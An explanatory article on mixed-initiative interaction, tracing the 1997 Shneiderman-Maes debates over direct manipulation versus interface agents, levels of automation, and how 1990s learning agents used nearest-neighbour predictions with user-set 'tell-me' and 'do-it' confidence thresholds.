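# Mixed-initiative interaction and the debate between direct manipulation and interface agents

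## What do direct manipulation, interface agents and mixed initiative mean?

Direct manipulation and interface agents are two ways for a person to get work done with a computer. With direct manipulation, the person does the work step by step, acting on objects visible on the screen. With an interface agent, the person hands some of the work to a program that has learned their habits and acts for them. Researchers in human-computer interaction argued over the two approaches in the 1990s, most publicly in two conference debates in 1997. Mixed initiative, an idea that predates that argument, is an arrangement in which either the person or the program may start an action.

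Direct manipulation, interface agents and mixed initiative all bear on how much an assistant, meaning any program that helps a user, should do unprompted. If it waits for every instruction, the user has to notice and decide everything. If it acts on its own guesses, some will be wrong, and the user then has to find and repair the mistakes.

### Direct manipulation

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, recalls coining the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 for a style he saw in systems that were already successful. His account appears in *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997), which contains excerpts from the debates. Shneiderman defines the style by three principles in *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces*. The objects and actions that matter to the user stay on display. The user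 works by physical actions, such as pointing or pressing labeled buttons, instead of typing commands in a complex syntax. Each operation is quick, small and reversible, and its effect shows immediately, which he specified in the debates as a screen update within 100 milliseconds.

Dragging a file into a folder is a common example of direct manipulation. Before graphical interfaces, a user moving an invoice into a folder for tax papers typed a command and had to remember its name, the order of the file and folder, and the exact spelling of both. A mistake produced an error message or moved the wrong file without any visible sign. On a graphical desktop, the invoice and the folder are both visible. If the invoice lands in the wrong folder, the user can see the mistake and drag it back.

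Shneiderman claims that novices can learn the basics of a direct manipulation interface from a demonstration, that error messages become rare, and that people feel less anxious because they can undo what they did. He also claims that they gain confidence because they start each action and can predict the response. He bases these claims mostly on systems that users already liked, so the benefits are best read as what good examples of the style achieve.

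In a 1994 talk published as *Collaborative Systems* (Grosz, 1996), the AI researcher Barbara Grosz observed that users who point and click no longer write programs or struggle with command languages, but they still have to tell the computer how to do what they need at the level of the task. For example, someone with two hundred invoices scattered over a disk must still find and move them. Nothing in the interface represents that the files are invoices or that the user wants them together by April.

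Direct manipulation can include automation. Shneiderman gives the example of a car radio, where the driver tunes to a station, holds down a button to store it, and can then return to it with one press. Word processors of the period similarly let users record a series of commands and replay it. In both cases the machine repeats what the user has specified and does not have to infer what the user wants.

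### Interface agents

An interface agent has to infer what the user wants. Middleton's review of the field, *Interface agents*, traces the idea to Alan Kay and Nicholas Negroponte, who both hoped that people would move from manipulating systems directly to working through agents that took care of the details. Kay was himself one of the pioneers of the graphical interface.

Negroponte, who co-founded the MIT Media Lab, compared the ideal interface to a well-trained English butler who answers the phone, recognizes the callers and knows when to disturb his employer. He also observed that if your secretary falls ill, it does not help much for the agency to send Albert Einstein, because a secretary's usefulness comes from shared knowledge. An agent would therefore need to know both its subject and the user's tastes and acquaintances in relation to that subject. Apple's 1987 video about an imagined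 computer, the Knowledge Navigator, portrayed its agent much like a butler, as a helpful young man in a bow tie.

Pattie Maes, also at the Media Lab, built working agents for more modest jobs: scheduling meetings, filtering email and news, and choosing books. She compared them to personal assistants. In the debates with Shneiderman, she named four ways an agent differs from ordinary software, which the invoice example can illustrate. Suppose a program has observed its user dragging one invoice after another into the tax folder.

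- It is personalized: it holds a record of this user's habits, preferences and interests, such as where this user's invoices go.
- It can take the initiative. When a new invoice arrives, the program can offer to file it, or file it, without waiting for a command.
- It is long-lived, and keeps running while the user does other things.
- It is adaptive. If the user starts sending invoices to an accountant instead, the program changes its behavior to match.

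Many programs have one or two of these properties. A nightly backup runs for years without attention, but it works the same way for every user and never changes its routine. Maes wanted all four. She used the word "agent" because such a program acts on the user's behalf, as a travel agent buys a ticket based on what he knows about the customer. She avoided "intelligent agent" and "autonomous agent", which she thought caused even more trouble than "agent".

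People with too much to do hand some of it to others, and the case for delegating to an agent is that it can reduce their workload in the same way. An agent can also fail to do this. Middleton sorts the difficulties into knowing the user, interacting with the user, and being competent to help, and notes that an eager assistant that keeps interrupting with irrelevant information adds to the work it was supposed to reduce.

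### Mixed initiative

The term "mixed initiative" comes from computer-assisted instruction (CAI). Jiang and Arkin (2015), in *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction*, trace its first known use to Jaime Carbonell in 1970. Carbonell worked at the research company Bolt Beranek and Newman, and his paper *AI in CAI* (1970) describes a set of programs called SCHOLAR. He used the term in the title of his MIT doctoral thesis that same year, *Mixed-initiative man-computer instructional dialogues*.

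Earlier teaching programs worked from what Carbonell called frames, which were pieces of text, questions and expected answers that a teacher had typed in beforehand. These programs could not answer questions the teacher had not foreseen. SCHOLAR generated its text, questions and answers from a network of linked facts about the geography of South America. It could use the same facts to quiz the student and to answer the student's questions. At first, "mixed initiative" meant only that the program and the student could take turns leading in this way.

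Since then, researchers have not agreed on a definition of mixed initiative. Ramakrishnan, Capra and Pérez-Quiñones (2002), in *Mixed-Initiative Interaction = Mixed Computation*, cite Novick and Sutton's remark that people think they can recognize mixed initiative when they see it, even if they can't define it. James Allen of the University of Rochester gave one of the most widely used definitions in 1999. He described it as a flexible strategy in which each party contributes what it does best and, in the most general case, the parties work out their roles as they go along instead of fixing them in advance.

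Allen also distinguished levels of mixed initiative, and Ramakrishnan and colleagues explain several of them using the example of a telephone line for ordering pizza. The system asks in turn for size, topping and crust. At the level of *unsolicited reporting*, one party volunteers information out of turn. For example, when asked about size, the caller says he would like sausage. The system notes this, asks about size again, and later skips the question about toppings. Ramakrishnan and colleagues write I for the party with the initiative and R for the party responding, with c for the caller and s for the system. A plain question and answer is (Is Rc). The sausage exchange is (Is (Ic Rs) Rc), because the caller's remark and the system's acknowledgment come between the system's question and the caller's answer. The caller may give the three items in any order and several at a time, so the conversation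 can take 13 courses, only one of which follows the system's script.

At a further level, either party can open a *subdialogue*, for instance to clear up an answer the system could not interpret. At the most sophisticated level, the parties *negotiate* who takes the lead.

An invented exchange shows all of these. A user types, "File last month's invoices." The program replies, "By client or by date?", which opens a subdialogue. The user answers, "By client, and leave out the one from Harmon, I'm disputing it." The program hadn't asked about Harmon, so that is unsolicited reporting. The program then reports something unasked too, and offers to negotiate who will handle it, "Two of the invoices have the same number. Shall I sort that out, or would you rather look?" The user settles it with "I'll look. You get on with the rest." The lead has passed between them several times in five messages,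 and by the end the user and the program are each working on part of the job.

Definitions of mixed initiative differ on whether the program must be able to take the lead or only offer to. Jiang and Arkin, who write about teams of people and robots, take the strict view that an initiative is mixed only when each member has the authority to seize it from the other. They divide a mission into setting the goal, planning and execution, and count how many of the three are open to both sides. A robot that only executes its operator's plan scores zero. By this test, many systems that their designers call mixed-initiative are one-sided, because the human can take control from the robot but the robot can never take it from the human. The strict view has some merit for rescue robots, because an operator may be exhausted or out of contact. An assistant that files invoices hardly needs the power to overrule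 its user, so a looser definition is enough, in which either side may start an action, ask a question or take over part of the task.

Some saw mixed initiative, in this looser sense, as a way out of the argument about agents. Marti Hearst, introducing the 1999 essays by Allen, Horvitz and colleagues in *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, described the argument as one between total automation and user control, and suggested that mixed initiative might be the missing link between artificial intelligence and interface design. "Total automation" is a little unfair to Maes. In a passage that Middleton quotes, she writes that "human and computer agents both initiate communication, monitor events and perform tasks", which is very nearly a definition of mixed initiative. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, addresses the practical question of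 how to combine automated services with direct manipulation in one program.

### A ladder from manual work to full automation

The best-known scale for how much an assistant does comes from work on underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. Fully independent machines were not yet possible, so they looked at how a human operator and a computer might divide the work. Their original table ran to three pages, but most people know it as a list of ten lines, which Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) reproduce in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* in order to criticize it. Here is a paraphrase of the list:

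| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| 1 | The human decides and does everything |
| 2 | The computer lists all the options |
| 3 | The computer narrows them to a few |
| 4 | The computer suggests one |
| 5 | The computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves |
| 6 | The computer allows a limited time for a veto, then acts |
| 7 | The computer acts, and always informs the human afterwards |
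| 8 | The computer acts, and informs the human only on request |
| 9 | The computer acts, and itself determines whether to inform the human |
| 10 | The computer decides and acts alone |

Levels 4 to 6 matter most for assistants. When a new invoice arrives, a program at level 4 highlights the tax folder and leaves the dragging to the user. At level 5 it shows a "Move to Taxes?" button and moves the invoice only if the user presses it. At level 6 it announces that it will move the invoice in ten seconds unless the user cancels. The program guesses the same folder in all three cases, but if the user is out of the room, the invoice moves only at level 6.

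Even a small step between the lower levels of the ladder can change how often the assistant is right. Middleton reports that MailCat, a program that proposed folders for incoming email, ranked the correct folder first 60 to 80 percent of the time and among its top three 80 to 98 percent of the time. The program was therefore more accurate at level 3, where it offered a few folders, but the user had to choose among them.

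Johnson and colleagues criticize the ladder on several grounds, at least three of which affect its use here. Sheridan and Verplank designed it for "a single elemental decisive step", but others later applied it to whole jobs. Filing one invoice is a single step, but preparing a tax return takes hundreds, and a program might reasonably be on a different rung for each. The order of the rungs is also less clear than their numbering implies. A program that cuts two hundred options down to three is only at level 3, but if the user has no other way to see the remaining 197, the program has made most of the decision.

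The last complaint is more fundamental. In the original table only the human can request options, so the ladder assumes that a person has already started the task. It measures how much the computer does from then on, but not who noticed that there was something to do. These can vary independently. A program that interrupts every few minutes with a suggestion never gets past level 4, though it often takes the initiative. Another program may handle an entire job at level 10 but start only when its user tells it to.

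Neither of these follows from how capable the program is. Johnson and colleagues separate two meanings of "autonomy": self-sufficiency, the ability to do a task without help, and self-directedness, freedom from outside control. A machine at a middle level of automation may be able to do every part of the task and still not be free to start it. Better engineering can make the machine more capable, but somebody still has to decide how much freedom to give it.

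## What did Shneiderman and Maes disagree about?

Shneiderman wanted people to keep control of their software so that they could take responsibility for what it did. Maes expected people to have so much to do, on such complicated computers, that they would have to let programs do part of it for them. The two debated this in public twice in 1997, in January at the Intelligent User Interfaces conference (IUI 97) and in March in Atlanta at CHI 97, a large annual conference on human-computer interaction. *Why Johnny Can’t Use Agents* (2025), a study of today's agent software, still calls their exchange canonical.

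Maes took a stronger position in print than at the debate. *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation* (Maes, Shneiderman and Miller, 1997) set out both cases for the March debate, and in it Maes wrote that direct manipulation "will have to give way to some form of delegation". In a 1995 *Wired* interview, quoted in an Elon University collection of predictions, she had gone further, calling agents "the only solution" to the complexity of the online world and saying she didn't think better interfaces would solve it. Yet at the debate she told the audience that agents complemented direct manipulation and were not an alternative to it. In his reply, Shneiderman congratulated her on the change.

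CHI 97's press release for the March debate, *Software Agents Hotly Debated at Conference on Computers and Human Factors* (1997), described successful agents as "very rare today". So Shneiderman could cite two decades of working products, while Maes had mostly prototypes.

### What the eye can find

Shneiderman began by arguing that people could cope with seeing 4,000 items or more on a screen if a designer arranged them well. Screens of the time showed about 40 icons in two or three windows. One of his examples was FilmFinder, which shows every film as a colored dot. The dot's horizontal position gives the film's year, its vertical position gives its popularity in video stores, and its color gives its type. A user who wants a short, recent drama drags a slider to remove the long films, presses a button for drama and zooms in on the last few years. Once fewer than 25 films are left, their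 titles appear, and clicking on one brings up a description and the cast. The display redraws as the slider moves, so the user sees immediately if a limit of 90 minutes has removed almost every film.

A version of the same software produced a more surprising result for Maryland's Department of Juvenile Justice. It plotted 4,700 young offenders by age and by how many days the department had taken to decide on a treatment plan. Many more cases were over the 25-day limit than the department had expected. The plot also showed some yellow lines, which Shneiderman's team took for a bug. When they clicked on the lines, they found that these represented youths from one county who had all come in on the same day on the same charge, possession of narcotics. The police had picked them up in drug raids, and the department had put them all on treatment plans at the same time. Shneiderman said it was hard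 to see how anyone could program an agent to anticipate everything the eye can pick up in a tenth of a second.

Shneiderman was right that nobody would have thought to write a rule for drug raids. But the pattern showed up because the display had waiting time on one axis. The youths had all waited equally long, so their dots lined up. They would have scattered on a plot of age against height. A program that searched for groups of records with the same county, date and charge could also have found the raids, without anyone having raids in mind. It would probably have found plenty of coincidences too, which somebody would have had to go through. The example is good evidence for giving people an overview, but it doesn't show as clearly that a program couldn't help them read it.

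LifeLines, another of Shneiderman's examples, gave an overview of one young offender's case history, drawn as lines on a single screen. The lines showed a stay in a detention center, a drug-abuse program, and, with a thicker line, a placement after a court had found him guilty of auto theft. Clicking on the drug program highlighted everything connected with it, including the breaking-and-entering case that had led to it. Critical facts, such as a mention of suicide risk, stayed on the overview. Shneiderman's group was adapting the design for medical records with IBM. He claimed that users of such displays feel in control and can therefore be responsible for their decisions.

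Maes didn't dispute any of this, but she replied that Shneiderman had picked information that someone had already organized. Films have dates and lengths, which can go on an axis. She said the Web had no such structure, because so many different people had built it and it kept changing, so it was impossible to visualize. An audience member told Shneiderman more bluntly that his demonstrations were beside the point, since the agent side would happily use the best visualization it could get.

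### Why Maes thought people would have to delegate

Maes argued that, twenty years earlier, a computer typically had one user, and every file was where that user had put it. By 1997 the screen gave access to a network that changed whether or not the user did anything. Most users had once been professionals, but the new ones were ordinary consumers who couldn't program their video recorders. The number of tasks also kept growing, so even people who could do all of them would have to delegate some.

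Maes described several agents from the Media Lab. Letizia, built by Henry Lieberman, recorded the Web pages a user visited and extracted the common keywords. It then followed links from the current page to look for others the user might like. If someone who often read about scuba diving opened an entertainment site, Letizia would point out a link that led to pages about diving in Florida. The Remembrance Agent ran inside the text editor Emacs. When the user opened a message, it brought up earlier messages from the same sender, one of which might still need a reply. Firefly tracked each user's tastes in entertainment and told them about new films. It used collaborative filtering, which recommends what people with similar tastes have liked.

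All of these could supply something the user hadn't thought to ask for, unlike FilmFinder, which did nothing until the user began a search.

Kasbah's agents didn't only make suggestions; they bought and sold on the user's behalf. Maes gave the example of someone selling a second-hand CD of U2's *The Joshua Tree*, who tells the agent to start at $12, go no lower than $9, sell within two months, and be tough, dropping the price only near the end. The agent then negotiates with buyers or their agents. An agent that lowered the price evenly would be asking $10.50 after a month, but a tough one would still be asking nearly $12. The seller avoids haggling over ten dollars, and the worst the agent can do on price is accept $9 for a CD that might have sold for $12. Maes's group had tested Kasbah with 200 people and was setting up a trial for all 15,000 people at MIT.

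In his written statement, Shneiderman doubted that a computer could work out people's intentions so easily, or that vague statements of a goal were usually effective. This objection applies to Letizia, which inferred an interest in diving from the pages someone had read, but hardly to Kasbah, where the seller specifies the item, price range, deadline and bargaining style. Kasbah is rather like the control panels that Shneiderman recommended as an alternative to agents, where the user sets the parameters and the software runs by itself. Maes had also allowed for firm instructions in her 1995 interview. As Elon University quotes her, a user could mark a rule as "soft", so that the agent might replace it with what it had learned, or as "hard", so that it could not. The $9 floor works like a hard rule. She and Shneiderman could probably have agreed on Kasbah, and their main disagreement was about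 agents that guess what the user wants.

In his paper for IUI 97, Shneiderman worried that when a program guesses and makes a surprising change, users have to stop and see what has happened. They may then become anxious because they can't tell what the program will change next or how to get back to where they were. If the program asks first, the question can break their concentration. He thought even occasional surprises would put people off, and pointed to pilots who disengage their automatic systems. Maes agreed that users should never feel out of control, but she regarded this as a problem for designers to solve by making sure users could understand an agent and take back control when they wanted.

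### Cars, control and Lanier's objection

Maes disagreed with people who said that good visual interfaces would make agents unnecessary. She said that even if her car had a perfect interface for fixing the engine, she still wouldn't fix it, because she didn't want to bother with fixing cars. Her point seems right. Shneiderman's displays make work faster and easier to follow, but the user still has to do it, and people would rather not do some of it at all.

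Maes used the same analogy to answer the complaint that delegation means giving up control. She agreed that it means giving up some, but said that when she tells a mechanic which part to fix, she doesn't mind not knowing how he does it, as long as the job is more or less satisfactory. However, a car's owner can tell whether it runs. It is much harder for a user to tell whether an agent that recommends ten Web pages has missed a better one, because the user never sees the pages it left out. The owner also chooses to bring the car in, whereas Letizia and Firefly made suggestions unprompted. They were more like a mechanic who opens the hoods of parked cars because he has heard an odd noise, and that would need some other justification. So the analogy is a much better argument for delegation than for letting the agent take the initiative.

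Maes also addressed the objection that agents make their users dumb, which she attributed to Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for his work on virtual reality. She admitted that if she never fixed her car, she would never learn about cars. She said this was no problem as long as she could always call someone, and that she would rather learn about other things.

This answers a worry about losing skills, which researchers later studied by experiment, but Lanier made a different argument in *Agents of Alienation*. He described a process that starts when a person defers to a program because it is supposed to be smart. She begins to think of the program as being like a person, and then of herself as being like the program. She limits herself to the program's categories, and if it also holds a model of her, she drifts toward behavior that fits the model. The program then looks clever because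 she has become easier to predict. Lanier thought he saw this happening to owners of the Newton, Apple's handheld computer, who contorted themselves to take simple notes on it. In another essay, he warned that people might adjust in this way gradually and without noticing, since novices already blamed themselves when a computer was hard to use.

The car analogy doesn't answer this, because a mechanic doesn't influence where the owner wants to drive. An agent that selects someone's reading may change what she wants to read next. If it does, her satisfaction is poor evidence that it selected well. However, Lanier had no measurements showing that users changed in this way. He relied on his own observations and a five-step argument, but someone could defer to a program without coming to think of herself as like it.

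Lanier and Maes were closer on what to do about it. Lanier said he would be satisfied if users could edit an agent's profile of them, though he thought this would "murder" the agent. In his view, a program is an agent only while its user has given up understanding it. Maes, on a slide that Shneiderman read out approvingly, told designers to make the user model available to the user. By her definition, a program that acts for its user in the background is still an agent no matter how much of it the user can edit, so much of their remaining disagreement was about the word "agent".

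### Who is responsible when delegation fails?

Shneiderman said that responsibility was the central issue of the debate. He thought people could take responsibility for an action if they could see what it would do and decide whether to do it. When a program acts out of sight, they are more likely to blame the computer. He complained that the press already blamed computers for failures, when the cause was always a programmer or an operator. Words like "intelligent" and "autonomous" made this worse.

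He also thought these words misled designers into neglecting the interface. A leading AI researcher had told him that 30 years of work on automatic planning had largely gone to waste for this reason. Users praised the finished systems but wanted to change the parameters, which the designers hadn't put in the interface.

Maes agreed that people should take responsibility for their agents, because the software runs on their behalf, but she didn't see why this was a special problem for agents rather than software in general. She also denied that agents had to look like people, and told Edge in an interview that whether to give an agent a personality was a separate design question. Shneiderman had searched Firefly's website for agents and found only an attractive direct manipulation interface, though the company had once been called Agents, Inc. Maes replied that the agent was there but invisible,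 as the most successful ones were.

The debate included a small example of failed delegation. In March, Maes suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was some sort of agent. Alan Wexelblat was using that camera to photograph the event as they spoke. Shneiderman later found that almost all the slides were unusable. The camera focused on whatever was in a narrow area at the center of the frame. Wexelblat didn't know this and pointed it at the stage, so it focused on the poster behind the speakers.

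Shneiderman took part of the blame for not giving Wexelblat proper instructions. He thought Wexelblat might share it as the direct user, and the manufacturer might share it for a design that lacked appropriate feedback. He assigned none to the camera. Shneiderman had delegated the photography to Wexelblat, who had delegated the focusing to the camera. Wexelblat pressed the button for every picture, so in one sense he had complete control. But he had no sign of what the button would do, and he couldn't discover a mistake until the film was developed, when it was too late to correct it.

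This supports Shneiderman's view that control is worth little without understanding. But the automation wasn't necessarily a mistake, because a mark in the viewfinder over the point of focus could have saved the pictures. Maes could fairly have said that an untrained photographer also takes blurred pictures with a manual camera, though he at least knows that he has to focus it. With autofocus, Wexelblat had no reason to think about focusing, and this seems to be a special problem for software that takes over a task.

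Neither explained what taking responsibility would involve. It could mean paying for an agent's mistake or only correcting it. In 1995, in another passage quoted by Elon University, Maes had predicted that people would question who was responsible if an agent bought something its user didn't want.

### What each of them conceded

Maes conceded that an agent can't replace a good interface. An agent could never predict every film she might want, so she would still have to look some up, and users had to be able to bypass it. She said that her field had learned "the hard way" to pay attention to understanding and control. She also suggested adding an agent to FilmFinder that would learn the user's tastes and highlight parts of the display. She said people sometimes want to be couch potatoes and wait for a suggestion instead of working the sliders.

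Shneiderman conceded "half a point" about programs that adapt. He now said that the interface had to be predictable, but the machinery underneath could adapt freely. When he saved a file, for instance, the computer might rearrange the disk in complicated ways, but he could always get the file back. Similarly, a driver turns the key and steps on the gas, and the engine adjusts itself to the temperature and the fuel mixture. He was willing to count collaborative filtering as machinery of this kind, and he praised Firefly.

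It isn't clear that Firefly fits the engine comparison. An engine adapts so that the pedal will keep doing the same thing, whereas Firefly adapted so that different users would see different films. Users could predict what its buttons would do but not what it would recommend. If Shneiderman could accept this, he had conceded more than half a point, because an agent could then show its guesses as long as the user was free to ignore them, which is very nearly the combination Maes proposed.

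One questioner wondered whether the two positions would eventually merge into a "Shneider-Maes". Another got Shneiderman to say that he favored more automation, provided users kept their sense of control and their responsibility, and then asked what he disliked about agents. Shneiderman answered from his closing slide that he wanted tests of real users doing real tasks, and that he thought the idea of an intelligent agent limited designers' imagination.

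### What still divided them

Maes thought they disagreed largely because they worked on different problems. Shneiderman's users were mostly professionals with well-organized data, while hers were untrained people who might spend a couple of hours a week on the Web. This explains some of the disagreement, but FilmFinder was suitable for anyone who wanted to rent a film, and Firefly recommended films too. Both systems could help the same person choose a film, and a bad choice would waste an evening with either. Here they disagreed about whether people would rather search for a film or have one suggested to them. Presumably many people want both, at different times.

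They disagreed more sharply about the consequences of errors. Someone in the audience asked about medical systems and cockpits, where decisions are urgent and people make mistakes. Maes said she had deliberately worked on problems where an error doesn't do much harm, such as recommending the wrong Web page, because she thought it would be very hard to make agents that were always right. Shneiderman said operators in an emergency can only do what they have rehearsed. If they aren't sure what an automatic system will do, they will switch it off, even when it could have helped.

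Both answers limit how widely the arguments apply. Letizia's success with Web pages would be weak evidence that an agent should adjust a patient's medication. Similarly, the fact that pilots switch off an autopilot they don't understand is weak evidence that people will reject film recommendations.

Tests could have settled some of the disagreement, and Shneiderman urged researchers to measure how long people took to learn a system, how fast they worked with it, how many errors they made and how much they remembered later. But neither he nor Maes reported an experiment that compared an agent with direct manipulation on the same task. Shneiderman's paper included a claim that people found information faster with FilmFinder and a similar program for houses than with natural language queries, but typing a question is not the same as using an agent. Maes mentioned Kasbah's 200 testers but gave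 no results. Shneiderman's claim that surprises drive users away could also be tested, and others later studied it.

### What they have said since

Microsoft bought Firefly in 1998. The next year, Shneiderman returned to the subject on a panel with Lieberman. *Agents vs. direct manipulation* (Sánchez, Etzioni and colleagues, 1999) records the panel, which was about navigating the Web.

Shneiderman and Maes met again at CHI 2017, where Microsoft's *Panels and Special Interest Group sessions* lists them both on the panel *Human Computer Integration versus Powerful Tools*. The organizers used "integration" to mean a partnership in which people and software both act with some autonomy. The panel was to debate whether this was a necessary and desirable next step or would weaken people's control and make machines less predictable. The published abstract doesn't attribute either view to a particular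 panelist. In 2021 they were on another panel, which Wang, Maes and colleagues organized around a similar choice. *Designing AI to Work with or for People* describes it as a choice between AI as a collaborator and AI as a "supertool", Shneiderman's word for a powerful tool that stays under human control.

Shneiderman looked back on the 1997 debates in *Human-Centered AI*, in Issues in Science and Technology. He wrote that both views had value, but that it was dangerous to begin a design from machine autonomy. He listed stock market flash crashes, fatal accidents with self-driving cars and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes as consequences of that approach, but he didn't show that the preference for autonomy was to blame in each case. He proposed that every robot should have the equivalent of a flight data recorder so that investigators could find out what went wrong.

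Shneiderman had also generalized his concession about automation. In slides from October 2021, he put automation and human control on separate axes, so that a design could be high on both. The ten-level scale from the 1970s has no place for such a design, because each step toward automation reduces human control. His example was the digital camera, which is highly automated but still lets its owner take the picture she wants. It also shows her the picture immediately.

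Maes remains optimistic about agents but is critical of the people now building them. When Rogers called her in January 2025 for the WIRED article *AI Agents Are Here. How Much Should We Let Them Do?*, she told him that "extremely naive" engineers were spending too little time on how people and computers interact, and that their recklessness could bring on another AI winter, a period when interest and funding collapse. She also said that agents were still easy to trick and that users trusted answers they shouldn't. Shneiderman made a similar complaint in 1997, that agent researchers paid too little attention to the interface.

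Lieberman has also returned to the question. In *MIND (Mixed-Initiative Next-gen Design)*, Dinakar, Lieberman and Wu (2025) argued that better algorithms alone won't fix the unpredictable outputs and lack of transparency of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They called for designs that combine agents with direct manipulation.

Shneiderman still objects to the word "agent". In *155th NOTE on Human-Centered AI*, Shneiderman (2026) described an exchange before his own keynote that March with Chirag Shah, who studies how people look for information. Shneiderman told Shah that only people have goals and intentions, and that any computer is just a tool, or a supertool. Shah agreed that this was literally correct but thought it might understate what was at stake. He pointed out that a hammer doesn't change what its users believe they know or reduce their motivation to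 learn. He thought AI systems did these things because companies deploy them as if they had agency, even though they don't. Lanier had raised a similar worry, but Shah also wanted someone to measure it. He suggested a competition to build a search interface that was measurably better for learning than a blank prompt window.

In the keynote, Shneiderman proposed a new interface for ChatGPT. The user would start with a request in ordinary language, and a control panel beside it would show the available goals, styles, tones and formats. He said ChatGPT already had 25 built-in styles, but most users didn't know about them. The software could set the defaults and make recommendations, and the user could change any of them. Including natural language was a considerable change for Shneiderman, who had dismissed it as a failure in 1997, but he has always recommended visible controls. He believed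 the design would encourage people to take on more ambitious tasks, but he didn't report a test of it.

The proposal is mainly about helping users say what they want. Shneiderman had discussed Ryen White's work on search agents in the talk, and White wrote to him afterwards that he found questions of control especially interesting now that AI could take on long-running, complex tasks. In such tasks, many choices come up after the user has filled in the panel and left.

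## How did the assistants of the 1990s guess what users wanted?

Shneiderman's sharpest objection in 1997 was to software that guesses what people want. By then researchers had built two different kinds. At the MIT Media Lab, Maes and Robyn Kozierok wrote agents that looked for similar situations in a user's past and predicted that she would do the same thing again. At Microsoft Research, Horvitz and his colleagues on the Lumiere project tried to infer what people were attempting, and whether they were stuck, from how they used the mouse and keyboard. Lumiere led to the Office Assistant, the widely mocked animated paperclip that appeared in Office 97.

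### Predicting from past cases

*Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) describes two agents, a mail clerk and a calendar manager, with the same basic design. Each was meant to learn most of what it needed by recording what its user did. Other agents of the time relied on the user or an engineer to supply their knowledge. In Oval, a system for handling messages, users wrote their own rules. They had to spot where a rule would help, express it in a formal language and revise it when their habits changed. For UCEgo, which gave advice on the Unix operating system, engineers put in the knowledge beforehand. This took a huge amount of work, and the result didn't adapt to individual users.

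They set two conditions for this to work. The user has to repeat the same actions often, or there is nothing to learn. Those actions also have to differ between users, because if everyone filed invoices the same way, an engineer could write one rule for all of them.

The agent stores each of the user's actions with a description of the situation at the time. For a mail message, the description includes the sender, the recipients, the keywords in the subject line and whether the user has replied. *A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings* (Kozierok and Maes, 1992) used 32 such features for a meeting invitation, covering the meeting itself, any meetings it clashed with, and the user's schedule for that day and week. When a new invitation comes in, the agent calculates its distance from each stored one.

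It isn't obvious how far apart a director and a student are. The agents used a measure by Craig Stanfill and David Waltz, which counts two values of a feature as close if the user has responded to them in the same way. Write P(a|v) for the share of stored situations with value v in which the user took action a. The difference between two values u and v is a sum over all the actions:

difference(u, v) = Σ (P(a|u) − P(a|v))²

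Suppose a professor has accepted all ten invitations from her director, accepted five and declined five from Ann, a student, and declined all ten from a software salesman. The director and Ann differ by (1 − 0.5)² + (0 − 0.5)² = 0.5, while the director and the salesman differ by 1² + 1² = 2. If she also accepts every invitation from the dean, the difference between the dean and the director is 0. The agent then treats the two as interchangeable when predicting her replies, even though it has no information about what a dean is.

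Each feature also has a weight, which depends on how reliably its value in the new situation has gone with a particular action:

weight(u) = √(Σ P(a|u)²)

The sender has a weight of 1 when the invitation is from the director and √(0.25 + 0.25), or about 0.71, when it is from Ann, because her name is less help in predicting the reply. The agent multiplies the difference in each of the 32 features by that feature's weight and adds up the results to get the distance.

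The agent then uses only the closest cases, five of them in the calendar experiment. A case at distance d adds 1/d to the score of the action the user took in that case. Suppose the professor accepted in three of the five cases, at distances 2, 4 and 5, and declined in the other two, at distances 8 and 10. Accepting scores 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/5 = 0.95 and declining scores 1/8 + 1/10 = 0.225, so the agent predicts that she will accept.

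It also computes a confidence in the prediction:

confidence = (1 − (d₁/n₁) ÷ (d₂/n₂)) × (n₁ + n₂)/m

Here m is the number of closest cases. The nearest case with the predicted action is at distance d₁, and n₁ of the m cases have that action. The nearest case with any other action is at distance d₂, and n₂ of the m cases have other actions. A case counts toward n₁ or n₂ only if it is within a maximum distance, which is 12.0 for the calendar agent. The professor's invitation gives (1 − (2/3) ÷ (8/2)) × 5/5, or about 0.83. If the nearest refusal had been at distance 3 instead of 8, the agent would still predict that she accepts, but with a confidence of only 0.56. The last fraction lowers the confidence when few stored cases resemble the new one.

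When d₁/n₁ is larger than d₂/n₂, the result is negative and counts as zero. Both papers print the inequality the other way round, presumably by mistake.

### The "tell-me" and "do-it" thresholds

The user sets two confidence thresholds. The agent suggests the action if its confidence is above the lower threshold, "tell-me", and acts without asking if it is above the higher one, "do-it". It waits if its confidence is below both. If the professor has set "tell-me" at 0.3 and "do-it" at 0.8, the agent accepts the invitation by itself at a confidence of 0.83 but only suggests accepting at 0.56.

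The user can choose a different threshold for each kind of action, and Maes and Kozierok suggested setting "do-it" higher for actions that are harder to reverse. Payne, Edwards and Green (1997), in *Experience with Rule Induction and k-Nearest Neighbor Methods for Interface Agents*, applied the same idea to Magi, their mail agent at the University of Aberdeen. They reasoned that people can tolerate a message in the wrong mailbox, but that deleting or forwarding a message is more serious, so Magi needed higher confidence before doing either. Kozierok and Maes also suggested letting the calendar agent act alone only on meetings far enough in the future, which would presumably leave time to correct a mistake.

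After acting, the agent gives a report only if the user wants one. On Sheridan and Verplank's ladder that is level 8, while a suggestion the user must approve is level 5. An agent with these thresholds can therefore be at a different level for each invitation.

The thresholds were partly a response to Shneiderman. Four years before the debates, Maes and Kozierok accepted his argument that an agent that was sophisticated and autonomous from the start would make people feel they had lost control. Their own agent started with very little knowledge, so the user could watch it improve and hand over one kind of decision at a time. It could also explain a suggestion by showing the user the earlier cases behind it rather than a rule or formula.

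However, the confidence is calculated from a ratio of distances, and nothing in the formula ensures that 83 percent of the predictions with a confidence of 0.83 are right. A user who sets the "do-it" threshold at 0.8 can't know from the number alone how many mistakes she is accepting. Kozierok and Maes planned to show each user a graph of her agent's past predictions, right and wrong, so that she could set the thresholds where mistakes became less frequent. This is a sensible solution, but it needs a long record, ideally a separate one for each action. The threshold matters most for deletion, and an agent that has suggested only four deletions has hardly any record to show her.

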